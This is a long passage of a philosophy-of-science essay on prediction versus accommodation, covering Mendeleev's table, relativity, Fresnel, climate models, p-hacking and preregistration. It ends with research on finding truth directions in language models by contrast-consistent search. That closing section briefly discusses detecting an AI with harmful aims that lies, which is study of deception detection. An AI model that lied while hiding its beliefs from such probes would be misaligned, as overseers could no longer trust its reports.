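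*The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions of the properties of gallium* reports that Lecoq de Boisbaudran and the chemist Cleve, who worked on scandium, had each used triads, an older scheme that grouped similar elements in threes, to foresee the possibility of these elements. If so, gallium and scandium were not novel in Musgrave's sense, because a rival scheme also yielded them. The paper counts germanium and a corrected atomic weight for uranium as the independent successes.

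Mendeleev made several such corrections. Chemists calculated an element's atomic weight by multiplying its equivalent weight by its valence, the number of bonds each atom forms. They measured the equivalent weight from the proportions in which the element combines with hydrogen or oxygen. Many took beryllium's valence to be three, which gave an atomic weight of about 13.8. The periodic table had no suitable place for an element of that weight, but it had one between lithium (7) and boron (11). Mendeleev proposed a valence of two, which gives about 9.2. Later measurements of beryllium chloride gas, which did not rely on the table, supported this value. He also doubled uranium's accepted weight from 120 to 240, which was nearly right too.

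Brush calls these corrections *contrapredictions*. Scerri and Worrall agree that they counted as much as the new elements, and use this to argue that the new elements had no special role. But *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* classes contrapredictions as predictions, since nobody knew the correct values when Mendeleev proposed his. This seems right, and it means that a large part of the evidence supports the predictivists.

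Contrapredictions can also influence the measurements that are supposed to test them. When Lecoq de Boisbaudran learned that Mendeleev expected gallium to have a density of about 6.0, he found that sodium had contaminated his sample and measured it again. The prediction did no harm in this case, since the modern value is 5.9. Mendeleev also predicted an atomic weight of 125 for tellurium, instead of the accepted 128, because his table required it to be lighter than iodine, at 127. Chemists who repeated the measurement got values between 124 and 126, but tellurium is in fact heavier than iodine. We can no longer tell how much the prediction influenced them, but Dellsén worried about this kind of error.

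### Argon, and the predictions that failed

Scerri and Worrall's main example of a successful accommodation is argon, an unreactive gas that Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced in 1895. They measured its atomic weight as 39.9, and the periodic table had no place for it. Mendeleev first suggested that it was nitrogen in molecules of three atoms, but few people took this seriously. Chemists eventually added a new group to the table for argon and similar gases. Mendeleev called this a "glorious confirmation" of his law, and Scerri and Worrall argue that other chemists valued the accommodation as highly as any prediction.

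They answer the charge of fudging by saying that the new group had to meet strict conditions. For example, each gas's atomic weight had to lie between those of its neighbours. But argon's atomic weight is higher than that of the next element, potassium, which is 39.1. Mendeleev's 1904 table lists argon's as 38. Better support for the new group came from Ramsay, who used it in 1897 to predict another gas, with an atomic weight of 20, and found neon the following year. In any case, argon came too late to explain why chemists accepted the periodic law, which most American and British textbooks already included by 1890.

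Mendeleev also made predictions that failed. Scerri and Worrall cite nine predictions besides the famous three (gallium, scandium and germanium), of which five succeeded and four failed. They conclude that chemists who felt sure about germanium because of gallium and scandium would have been right only by luck. That is too harsh, because eight successes out of twelve, though poor for a law of nature, is far better than anyone could expect from guessing the weights and properties of unknown elements. *Mendeleev's predictions* also judges his record favourable overall. Chemists learned of many of the failures much later, so those failures couldn't have affected anyone's confidence in 1882.

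Barnes thinks that the predictions confirmed Mendeleev's background beliefs in the eyes of other chemists, which the accommodations could not do. This fits the contrast with Meyer. Mendeleev treated the periodic law as a law of nature and was willing to overrule measurements with it, while Meyer had warned that it would be rash to change accepted atomic weights on such an uncertain basis. The known elements fitted both men's tables, so they gave no reason to prefer Mendeleev's attitude to Meyer's, but the new elements and corrected weights did. The shared medal is compatible with this, because the Royal Society could honour both men for the table without deciding how far to trust Mendeleev's judgement.

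### Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight

General relativity allows a more direct comparison because it accounted for both an old fact and a new one. The old fact was the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the movement of Mercury's perihelion. The new one was that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which nobody had measured before the eclipse of 1919. If physicists gave extra weight to temporal novelty, the bending of starlight should have impressed them more than the movement of Mercury's perihelion.

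Brush found that physicists gave the bending of starlight no extra weight for being a new discovery, although the eclipse made Einstein famous with the public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brush reached similar conclusions about the revival of big bang cosmology and about the physicist Hannes Alfvén's theories of electrically charged gas in space. Mendeleev's periodic table was the first case in which Brush found that scientists did give predictions substantial extra weight.

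Physicists had good reasons to value Mercury's orbit highly as evidence for relativity. Astronomers had observed it for many years, whereas the eclipse results came from a few photographs, some of which seemed to contradict Einstein. People had also tried for half a century to explain the orbit without relativity and had found nothing satisfactory. Hardly anyone had yet looked for another explanation of the bending of starlight.

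These reasons also complicate the comparison. If the starlight measurements were weaker evidence in other ways and physicists still took them as seriously as Mercury's orbit, they may have given the measurements some credit for novelty. Brush's finding is therefore evidence against physicists giving predictions much extra weight, but it doesn't rule out their giving them a little.

### Fresnel's white spot

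In 1819 the physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the French Academy with a theory that light consists of waves. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that if this were true, a small round disc lit from a small hole should cast a shadow with a bright spot at its centre. Light waves from every point on the disc's edge travel the same distance to the centre of the shadow, so they arrive in step and reinforce each other. Poisson thought the prediction was absurd, but another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and found the spot.

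Fresnel won the prize, but Worrall found no sign in the Academy's reports that the white spot won the judges over to the wave theory, as it is usually said to have done for physicists. According to *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, the judges gave the spot no more weight than Fresnel's explanation of the fringes at the straight edge of a shadow, which had been known for decades, and if anything they emphasised the fringes more. Giere had interpreted the episode differently, and Douglas and Magnus list it among the cases that philosophers keep re-examining.

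If Worrall is right, this is what we would expect from Hitchcock and Sober's account. Fresnel had to fit only the wavelength of the light, so the judges could see that he hadn't overfitted his theory to the fringes. They had little need for a successful prediction to reassure them.

Mendeleev's readers had no such assurance. He never stated the periodic law precisely, so nobody could check which parts of the table it required and which he had chosen by judgement. Scerri and Worrall think this vagueness made the predictions less important, because a success from such a vague scheme might be luck. A single success would indeed prove little, but several would be good evidence that Mendeleev's judgement was reliable, and chemists had few other ways to assess it. People choosing between truth probes are more like Mendeleev's readers than Fresnel's judges.

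### False theories that made successful predictions

Many modern *scientific realists*, who believe that well-established theories are at least approximately true, defend a more cautious version of Whewell's view of surprising predictions. Like Worrall, they argue that it would be a miracle if a theory kept making successful novel predictions without being at least close to the truth.

Their critics reply with examples of false claims that led to successful predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ptolemy's astronomy and key claims in Johannes Kepler's *Mysterium Cosmographicum* of 1596. That book is best known for explaining the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits.

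Another example is the discovery of Neptune. Uranus kept straying from the path Newton's theory predicted, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the deviation. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of Le Verrier's position. Yet both men had started from a rule of thumb that puts the planet about 38 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and Neptune is only about 30 times as far.

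Realists usually answer that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that were responsible for it. This works well for Neptune. The prediction depended mostly on Newton's law of gravitation, and the wrong distance mattered little because astronomers mainly needed to know where to point the telescope. The answer helps less if false ideas produced the successes, as the critics claim about Kepler. The responsible parts are also easier to identify once later science has shown which parts were true. The philosopher Leconte concluded in 2017 that a successful prediction justifies believing that some part of the theory is true, but not which part.

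Mendeleev himself credited the wrong part of a theory. Physicists later kept the mathematics of the wave theory of light but dropped its supposed medium, the ether. Mendeleev thought the theory's success had established that the ether existed, and he put it in the periodic table as an element called newtonium, which does not exist. To estimate its atomic weight, he compared the weights of successive unreactive gases. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon about 9.5 times as heavy as helium. He extended this series to 23.6 and divided helium's atomic weight of 4 by it to get 0.17.

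### Climate models tuned to the past

Philosophers are still arguing about prediction and accommodation in climate science. A climate model is a computer program that calculates how air, water and heat move around the planet. Some processes, such as the formation of individual clouds, are too small to calculate directly, so the model represents them with adjustable numbers. Modellers sometimes *tune* these numbers until the model reproduces past temperatures. The dispute is about whether a match produced by tuning is evidence for the model.

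Suppose two models give different figures for how much greenhouse gases warm the planet and how much particles in the air cool it. The figures are invented and are in degrees Celsius.

| | Warming from gases so far | Cooling from particles so far | Net warming so far | Net warming if the gases' effect doubles and the particles disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

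Both models match the past exactly, but they disagree about the future, much as probe A and the refitted probe B do.

Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued in 2013 that climate modellers can use the same data for tuning and for testing, which many climate scientists say they shouldn't do. On their Bayesian view, each setting of a model's adjustable numbers is a hypothesis, and tuning tests these hypotheses against the data. The temperature record therefore supports the settings that fit it, and data left out of the tuning have no special status. Mathias Frisch replied in 2015 by defending weak predictivism, the view that a model's success with data it was not tuned to can support it more strongly than a match produced by tuning.

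Steele and Werndl may disagree with Frisch less than it seems. The past record supports Model 1's present settings over settings that would have produced no warming, as Steele and Werndl say. But it can't show whether Model 1 matches the record because it represents the climate well or because two errors cancel out. Someone who could trace every error in the model wouldn't need a separate test, but real models are too complicated for that, which favours Frisch's view in practice.

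A volcanic eruption could provide the missing test. If volcanic particles behave like the others, Model 1 implies two and a half times as much cooling from an eruption as Model 2 does. The eruption could have happened decades ago, as long as nobody used it to tune the models.

### Which cases people remember

The historical record gives little support to the idea that a fact counts for more just because it was discovered after the theory. Physicists and the Academy's judges gave full weight to facts that people had known for years. The best evidence that scientists gave predictions extra weight comes from Mendeleev's periodic table, where it was hardest to judge the theory directly. That fits weak predictivism, but it is only one case, and a disputed one.

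It is also a famous case, and philosophers tend to discuss famous cases. Suppose 1,000 theories each make one surprising prediction, and 100 of the theories are roughly true. If the true ones succeed 80 per cent of the time and the false ones 10 per cent, 80 true theories and 90 false ones will succeed. A successful prediction then raises the probability that a theory is true from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. But if historians remember all 80 successful true theories and only five of the successful false ones, it will look as if 94 per cent of theories with a successful prediction are true.

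Nobody knows the real numbers. Comparing prediction with accommodation would also require counting the theories that fitted all the known facts and then failed, and historians have even less reason to remember those.

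## How people judge predictions, and how research practice affects them

Philosophers had often assumed that people prefer predictions, but Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado knew of no earlier test when they wrote *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* (2023). The three psychologists asked people about an invented case with two doctors and two made-up diseases. Psychologists can change the timing of events in an invented case, which historians can't do with a real discovery such as that of gallium.

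The 101 participants, recruited online, read about a patient, Mr Smith, who describes his symptoms to two doctors. His hospital gives every patient the same twenty routine tests. Before the tests, one doctor says that Mr Smith has a disease called Ebrosis and predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 will come back positive, which they do. The other doctor, who doesn't know about this diagnosis, says, after seeing the symptoms and test results, that Mr Smith has Morinus. Some participants read about the doctors in the opposite order, which made no difference. The participants then rated from 0 to 100 how probable each disease was and how reliable each doctor was, and explained their ratings in writing.

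On average, participants rated the predicted diagnosis as slightly more probable. On one standard test, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time, which just misses the usual 5 per cent level. Because the ratings didn't follow a bell curve, the researchers also reported a second test, which gave 2 per cent. The difference in ratings of the doctors' reliability was clearer, at 0.3 per cent on either test. Participants were divided in their written answers.

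| Question | Favoured the doctor who predicted | Favoured the doctor who accommodated | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which diagnosis is more probable? | 29 | 13 | 59 |
| Which doctor is more reliable? | 33 | 11 | 57 |

Of the 29 people who found the predicted diagnosis more probable, 25 thought that making the prediction showed something good about the doctor, such as experience or knowledge of the disease. Fourteen thought that the doctor who made the accommodated diagnosis had relied too much on the tests, although the story didn't say so. Among the 13 who preferred the accommodated diagnosis, nine trusted a conclusion drawn from known results more than one drawn from expected results, and six suspected the doctor who made the prediction of looking for confirmation. Most of those with no preference pointed out that the evidence for both diagnoses was the same.

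People with no training in the debate came up with several of its main positions. The 25 reasoned from the prediction to the person who made it, much as White and Barnes do, and the largest group gave answers that resembled Howson's view.

It is a little surprising that the prediction didn't sway more people, because a doctor who knew that exactly three of the twenty tests would be positive, but not which, would have a 1 in 1,140 chance of guessing all three. Some participants may not have noticed that one doctor made a prediction, since few of those without a preference mentioned it.

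The story also has a flaw that makes the preference for prediction hard to interpret. Participants could infer from the first doctor's prediction that Ebrosis causes those three positive results, but only from the second doctor's diagnosis that Morinus causes them too. Some may have preferred Ebrosis because it more clearly fitted the results. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest a better version, in which both doctors independently reach the same diagnosis. They also suspect that the correct prediction made the test results seem more informative in general, which would have supported the second doctor's diagnosis too and made the difference smaller.

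### What scientists say

In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* (2024), the philosopher Samuel Schindler reports asking 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science what counts as better evidence for a theory.

| | New phenomena it correctly predicted | Known phenomena it explains | Both count the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 54.7% | 11.7% | 33.6% |
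| Social scientists | 36.4% | 21.1% | 42.5% |
| Philosophers of science | 54.7% | 12.8% | 32.6% |

Schindler offers two explanations for the social scientists' answers, but the survey doesn't show which is right. Societies may be so complicated that reliable predictions are rarely available, in which case it makes sense not to insist on them. Or social scientists may undervalue predictions, and their fields may be worse off for it.

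The survey also can't show whether the natural scientists are predictivists in the sense used here, because its question is about temporal novelty: it contrasts new phenomena with known ones. Mercury's orbit would count as a known phenomenon that general relativity explains, even if Einstein never used it to build the theory. Schindler avoided the word "accommodated" because it had confused people in a trial run, but "explains" covers both facts used to build a theory and facts that follow from it without having been used.

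Neither study shows that people are right to prefer predictions. Strittmatter and colleagues say they were not trying to find out how people should reason. The 25 participants who inferred skill from a correct prediction were right if doctors who make such predictions are better at diagnosis, regardless of how many people drew the inference.

Schindler defends asking scientists because philosophers already appeal to scientists' attitudes when they cite historical cases, and because scientists are the ones who have to weigh the evidence. That is a good reason to want to know what they think, but their opinion is evidence about who is right only to the extent that experience has corrected it. A chemist who has watched many theories succeed and fail may have learned something that she can't put into words. Nobody has practice diagnosing Ebrosis, so experience hasn't corrected anyone's judgments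 about it.

Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that some participants who suspected the first doctor of seeking confirmation may have thought he could influence the testing. In the story he can't, because the hospital runs all twenty tests on everybody. In real research, however, the person who makes a prediction often tests it too.

### Questionable practices on both sides

Syrjänen argues that for this reason prediction has no general or substantial advantage over accommodation. He thinks larger samples and cross-validation deal with overfitting better than prediction does. He accepts Mayo's point that a researcher who searches through forty correlations will probably find a false one, but a researcher who announces a correlation in advance can also find ways to get the result she wants. Scientists call this *p-hacking*, after the p-value, which measures how likely chance alone is to produce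 a result at least as strong as the one observed.

Suppose a researcher wrongly predicts that students who sleep with the window open get better exam marks. If she tests 100 students and analyses the results once, at the 5 per cent level, she has a 5 per cent chance of a false success. If she instead analyses the results after every 20 students and stops as soon as they are significantly in her favour, she has up to five attempts, and her chance of a false success rises to about 14 per cent. It rises further if she also tries leaving out students with unusual marks. She made her prediction before collecting any data, and each step may seem reasonable to her at the time.

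She might also have made twenty predictions and reported only the one that succeeded. If all twenty were false and the tests were independent, she would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success to report. As Syrjänen notes, this is the same problem as searching for correlations, even though she made every prediction before seeing the data.

He cites surveys in which researchers admit to both kinds of practice as evidence that they are common. The psychologist Mark Rubin tallied results from surveys, mostly of psychologists, and found that 43 per cent of respondents had at least once built a hypothesis from their results and presented it as if they had held it all along. The other figures come from Motyl and colleagues' 2017 survey of social and personality psychologists.

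| Practice | Admitted doing it at least once |
|---|---|
| Reported only the studies that worked | 84% |
| Left out some of the things they had measured | 78% |
| Collected more data after looking at the results | 66% |
| Dropped data after seeing what difference it made | 58% |
| Rounded a p-value down | 33% |
| Stopped collecting data early | 18% |

These figures don't show that p-hacking is the bigger problem, because a researcher who dropped data once in a thirty-year career counts the same as one who does it in every study. Surveys also define the practices differently, and some treat hiding a failed prediction as the same practice as inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results. Accommodators can also use the practices in the table. Lipton pointed out that someone who has found a promising correlation can drop a few awkward measurements to make it look stronger. Syrjänen replies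 that an accommodator has less need to do this, since they can look for a correlation that is already strong.

He also argues that searching for correlations does less harm when scientists already know enough to recognise a fluke. If a survey showed that people who trust their own abilities are unusually indecisive, psychologists would doubt it. Physicists and chemists have well-established theories that rule out most accidental patterns, while psychologists have fewer such theories. This seems right, but the same knowledge would also protect against p-hacking, because scientists can recognise an absurd prediction as easily as an absurd discovery.

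Syrjänen concludes that whether to prefer prediction or accommodation depends on how common and how harmful each practice is in a given field, and says that nobody has good figures. That conclusion is fair for the researcher with the sleeping students. But p-hacking requires some control over the data. If an examination board chose the students and analysed the marks once, her prediction would be safe from p-hacking, whereas anyone can search for correlations in data that someone else collected. Taking control of the data away from the theorist therefore removes the main weakness of prediction but not that of accommodation.

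### Data older than the hypothesis

Dellsén thinks accommodation has its own advantage. Scientists can't bias data in favour of a hypothesis that nobody has thought of yet, so data they gathered before forming a hypothesis are more likely to be accurate than data they gathered to test one. The more confident we are in the data, the more they support the hypothesis.

One of his examples is the French physicist René Blondlot, who announced in 1903 that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays. He claimed it made electric sparks slightly brighter. More than forty other French scientists reported seeing the same thing, but N-rays do not exist. Blondlot and at least some of the others were probably sincere. They expected brighter sparks and saw them. Dellsén counts such cases along with deliberate fraud, because the data are wrong either way.

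To work out how much this matters, he uses a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence, which Richard Jeffrey proposed:

P(H) = P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not D) × P(not D)

Here H is the hypothesis and D is the claim that the data are as the scientist reported them. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. If the data are certain to be accurate, the probability of H is 0.8. It falls to 0.79 if there is a 2 per cent chance that the scientist has distorted them, and to 0.7 if the chance is 20 per cent.

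So the size of the advantage depends on how often predictors distort their data. Dellsén cites a review of surveys by Daniele Fanelli in which 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had. He thinks this is too many to ignore, while Syrjänen cites the same review as evidence that fraud is too rare to matter much. If deliberate fraud were the only danger, Syrjänen would have the better case, since an advantage of 0.01 would rarely change anyone's mind. But Dellsén's argument also covers researchers who leave out measurements that don't suit them, and here Syrjänen's figures support it better than Dellsén's own do. In Motyl's survey, 58 per cent of the psychologists admitted to something like that.

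It is less clear that accommodation has the advantage. Suppose a clinic has recorded its patients' habits and blood pressure for twenty years. One researcher searches the records, notices that people who nap have lower blood pressure, and proposes that napping lowers it. Nobody at the clinic had this idea when taking the measurements, so it didn't bias them. But she may have tried forty other habits first. A second researcher starts with the idea that napping lowers blood pressure and then measures new patients herself. She hasn't searched the records for a pattern, but she may read the gauge slightly low for patients who nap.

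A third researcher also thinks of naps before seeing the records, and then opens them. His hypothesis predicts the old measurements, because he didn't build it to fit them, and nobody could have biased them in its favour, so he avoids both problems. Dellsén's argument favours the first researcher over the second, but her data are protected because they are older than the hypothesis, and a use-novel prediction can have the same protection. For example, the astronomers who measured Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century couldn't have biased their measurements in favour of Einstein's theory, because he hadn't proposed it yet.

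The first researcher's data are also safe only if she can't edit them. Once she has thought of naps, she has as much reason as anyone to decide that some of the old measurements look unreliable.

Dellsén suggests that accommodated data could help persuade people who distrust climate scientists, since even a determined sceptic can't reasonably say that scientists manipulated temperature records to suit a model that didn't yet exist. That is true of any particular model, but the idea that carbon dioxide warms the planet dates from the nineteenth century and is older than most of the measurements. The model's later date therefore won't reassure a sceptic who suspects the people who process the records.

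### Writing the plan down first

Many scientists now try to get the benefits of prediction through *preregistration*. Before seeing the data, they publish a dated document that states their hypothesis and how they will collect and analyse the data. Readers can then compare the finished paper with the plan. The second nap researcher might register a plan to measure 200 patients once each, at noon, leave nobody out and run a single test. If she then reports 140 patients measured in the evening, readers can ask why.

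Rubin (2022) explains that reformers partly blame psychology's many failed replications on researchers who pass off exploratory tests as confirmatory ones. A test is exploratory if the results may have influenced the hypothesis, and confirmatory if the hypothesis was fixed beforehand. Preregistration is supposed to let readers tell the two apart.

In *Preregistration and Predictivism*, the philosopher Hong Hui Choi argues that predictivism justifies preregistration, and that each kind of predictivist has a slightly different reason to support it. Someone who shares Lipton's worry, for example, might support it because readers would notice if a researcher adjusted a registered hypothesis to fit the results. Someone who follows Mayo might support it because they want to know how easily the researchers could have found a false result, and readers can see from the registered plan how many chances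 the researchers gave themselves. Daniël Lakens, a prominent defender of preregistration, justifies it in this second way.

In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) concludes that preregistration doesn't help readers judge how severe a test was in Popper's sense. He concludes that it doesn't help them judge severity in Mayo's sense either, if researchers may depart from the plan. For Popper, a test is severe if the predicted result would be improbable without the theory. Readers can judge that from the theory, the result and their background knowledge, without knowing what the researcher planned.

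The point about departures seems more serious in practice. Suppose the gauge gives odd readings one day, and the nap researcher leaves out the twelve patients she measured then. Even if she says so openly and gives a good reason, readers can't tell whether she would have found the readings odd if they had supported her hypothesis. Severity in Mayo's sense depends on what she would have done with different results, and a plan that allows for sensible exceptions doesn't determine that.

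The point about Popper is correct for readers who have all the data and know about every analysis, but most readers have only the published paper. Readers with full information would not need preregistration, just as Lipton's perfect detector of fudges would not need prediction.

Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that had no registered plan. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but the comparison did not show that they reported fewer positive results. Anne Scheel and colleagues examined *registered reports*, a stricter arrangement in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. Of 71 registered reports in psychology, 44 per cent supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of 152 ordinary papers.

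Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so better conduct may not explain the whole gap. Still, registered reports could plausibly improve conduct more than ordinary preregistration does. After ordinary preregistration, a researcher still needs a positive result if she wants an exciting paper. With a registered report, she gets a paper whatever the result, so she has less reason to distort her analysis or reporting.

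Neither arrangement stops a researcher's expectations from influencing a measurement. Blondlot expected brighter sparks, and he would still have seen them if he had registered that expectation in advance.

Suppose that predictions from true theories succeed 80 per cent of the time and predictions from false ones 5 per cent. A success is then 16 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. Now suppose that the theory's supporters take the measurements and report half of their failures as successes. True theories then appear to succeed 90 per cent of the time and false ones about 53 per cent, so a reported success is only 1.7 times as probable if the theory is true. If the supporters reported every failure as a success, the ratio would be 1, and a reported success would be no evidence for the theory.

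People can therefore count on prediction to help only if the theory's supporters can't influence either the new data or the scoring. Figures from a census office that has never heard of either probe meet the first condition. The second condition isn't met if a researcher who favours probe A can decide, after the figures are out, which disputed statements to count.

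## Experiments in which several directions fit the same known facts

Probes A and B are invented, but since 2022 researchers have found real probes that agree about one set of statements and disagree about another. Many of them came from a method that fits probes without using any known facts, which seemed to avoid the problem.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe fitted to people's labels may learn people's mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on logic instead. A clear statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. The method has five steps:

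1. The researchers write out each yes-or-no question with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". This is a *contrast pair*. One of the two texts is true, but nobody tells the fitting program which.
2. They run both texts through the language model and record the activations.
3. They normalise the activations by subtracting the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average over all the "No" texts from each "No" text. If one activation averages 8 for "Yes" texts and 3 for "No" texts, then values of 9 and 2 for the cat question become +1 and −1.
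4. They fit a linear probe that turns each text's score into a probability of being true.
5. They combine the two probabilities into one answer per question, and decide which answers mean "yes".

The third step is necessary because the word "Yes" affects the activations whether or not the answer is right. Without this step, a probe could classify every "Yes" text as true and every "No" text as false, and its outputs would always be consistent.

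In the fourth step, the program adjusts the weights to make a number called the *loss* as small as possible. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one pair is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a pair unless at least one of its probabilities is close to zero.

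| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last step, the probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This sorts the questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes", since a probe that got everything backwards could be just as consistent and confident. For their tests, Burns and colleagues tried it both ways and kept whichever was more accurate on the test questions. (They also describe a way to settle it without labels, using statements joined by "and".)

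So the labels are used for only one choice between two options. Almost every correct answer from a CCS probe is therefore a prediction in the technical sense.

The researchers tried CCS on six models and ten collections of questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten collections. Across the other five models, CCS was right an average of 71.2 per cent of the time. Prompting the models for an answer, and correcting for their tendency to favour one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe fitted to labels gave 83.7 per cent.

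They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most of the models were unaffected, but one model, UnifiedQA, became less accurate when prompted for answers, falling from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is good evidence that CCS was not just finding whatever the model was about to output, though it doesn't show what CCS was finding.

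### Burns's plan for choosing among the candidates

Collin Burns, a co-inventor of CCS, knew the method might find something like "what a human would say is true". He suspected that 2022 models might represent nothing better. But he expected a future model that knew more than people to represent both what people would say and what its own information supports, and he had a plan for telling the two apart.

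The plan assumes that such a model will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth. The model may benefit from computing whether a sentence is true and whether people would believe it, but it would rarely benefit from computing whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt asked about him. Researchers could then list the candidates by running a method like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature that isn't correlated with those already found. If one candidate represents what the model's information supports, they would only have to identify which one it is.

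Burns guessed that this would take one to three more bits of information. Three bits, the answers to three yes-or-no questions, are enough to pick one candidate out of eight. He thought that even needing ten bits, enough to pick one out of 1,024, might not be very different.

He suggested two ways to supply the missing bits without labels. One applies if the only candidates are the model's view and the human view. Researchers could then use questions so hard that only the model can answer them. The human candidate should give probabilities near 0.5, because people wouldn't know the answers, while the model candidate should give probabilities near 0 or 1.

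This would work for questions on which people have no opinion, but often they have a mistaken one. Most people would say Halmouth is larger than Dunwell, so probe B would be as confident as probe A. Researchers would need to know in advance which questions people have no opinion on. They could probably find some, since few people have an opinion about, say, the thousandth digit of an obscure constant.

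Burns's other suggestion, which he offered only as a rough sketch, applies to a model that also represents what an AI with harmful aims would say. This candidate differs from the truthful one exactly where such an AI would lie. Burns thought that a model simulating a deliberate liar might have to keep track of the liar's lies. If so, it should be easier to predict where the two candidates disagree from the activations involved in simulating the liar than from those behind the truthful candidate.

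Both suggestions would be useful if they worked, because they don't require anyone to find out whether a disputed statement is true. But unlike tests on disputed statements whose truth someone has established, they depend on guesses about how future models will represent people and liars.

### Other features that satisfy the same logic

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued against the idea that logical consistency could single out truth. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss.

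The proof uses a feature unrelated to truth, such as whether the question contains the letter z. If it does, p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0, and if it doesn't, the values are swapped. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero too.

A second theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, which treats high and low probabilities alike. Under this version, reversing any probe's answers to any set of questions, by replacing each probability p with 1 − p, leaves the total loss unchanged. Such reversals can therefore turn a probe with mostly correct answers into one with any other pattern of answers and the same loss.

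These theorems show that such probes are mathematically possible, but not that a weighted sum of a real model's activations could produce them or that the fitting program would find them. The letter z may have little effect on the activations, in which case no linear probe could follow it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", at random, to the end of each prompt about a film review. They then fitted 50 probes to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the probes' random starting weights. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance level, 50 per cent. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Simpler methods that look for the most prominent difference among the activations did the same.

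In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, and then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. (They may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.)

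The last of these experiments is the most similar to the case of probes A and B. The task was to name the topic of a text, and Alice answered some examples at the start of the prompt. She got them right except when the topic was a company, and explained that she gives wrong answers about companies because she doesn't like capitalism. The prompt did not contain her answer to the final question. On texts about other topics, the CCS probes did well. On texts about companies, almost half of them gave the answer Alice would have given, and most of the rest gave the right one.

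A researcher who tested these probes only on texts about animals and films would have had no reason to prefer either kind, but a few texts about companies would have been enough to tell the two kinds apart.

Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that there will be few enough candidates to list. A model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth.

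This is plausible, but the experiments with Alice don't establish it. Burns had already acknowledged that a model might represent a particular person's opinion if the prompt brought that person up, and these prompts mentioned Alice. We don't yet know how many such opinions a model represents when it reads an ordinary sentence that mentions nobody's views. Picking one from even a thousand would require only ten bits of information, so the number of candidates matters less than whether researchers can be sure the one they want is among them.

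### Twenty directions, or one?

Researchers can try to count the candidate directions by searching for more. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only question sets on which a probe fitted to labels was at least 90 per cent accurate.

The probes' average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, excluding the first direction lowered it from 92 to 91 per cent. Roger concluded that at least 20 directions are good candidates for the model's beliefs. Combinations of these directions often work too, so he estimated that finding the right one would take at least 20 bits, compared with Burns's one to three. Twenty bits are enough to choose among about a million possibilities.

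But Roger also found that after he removed a single direction from every statement's activations, neither CCS nor a probe fitted to labels did better than chance. That direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

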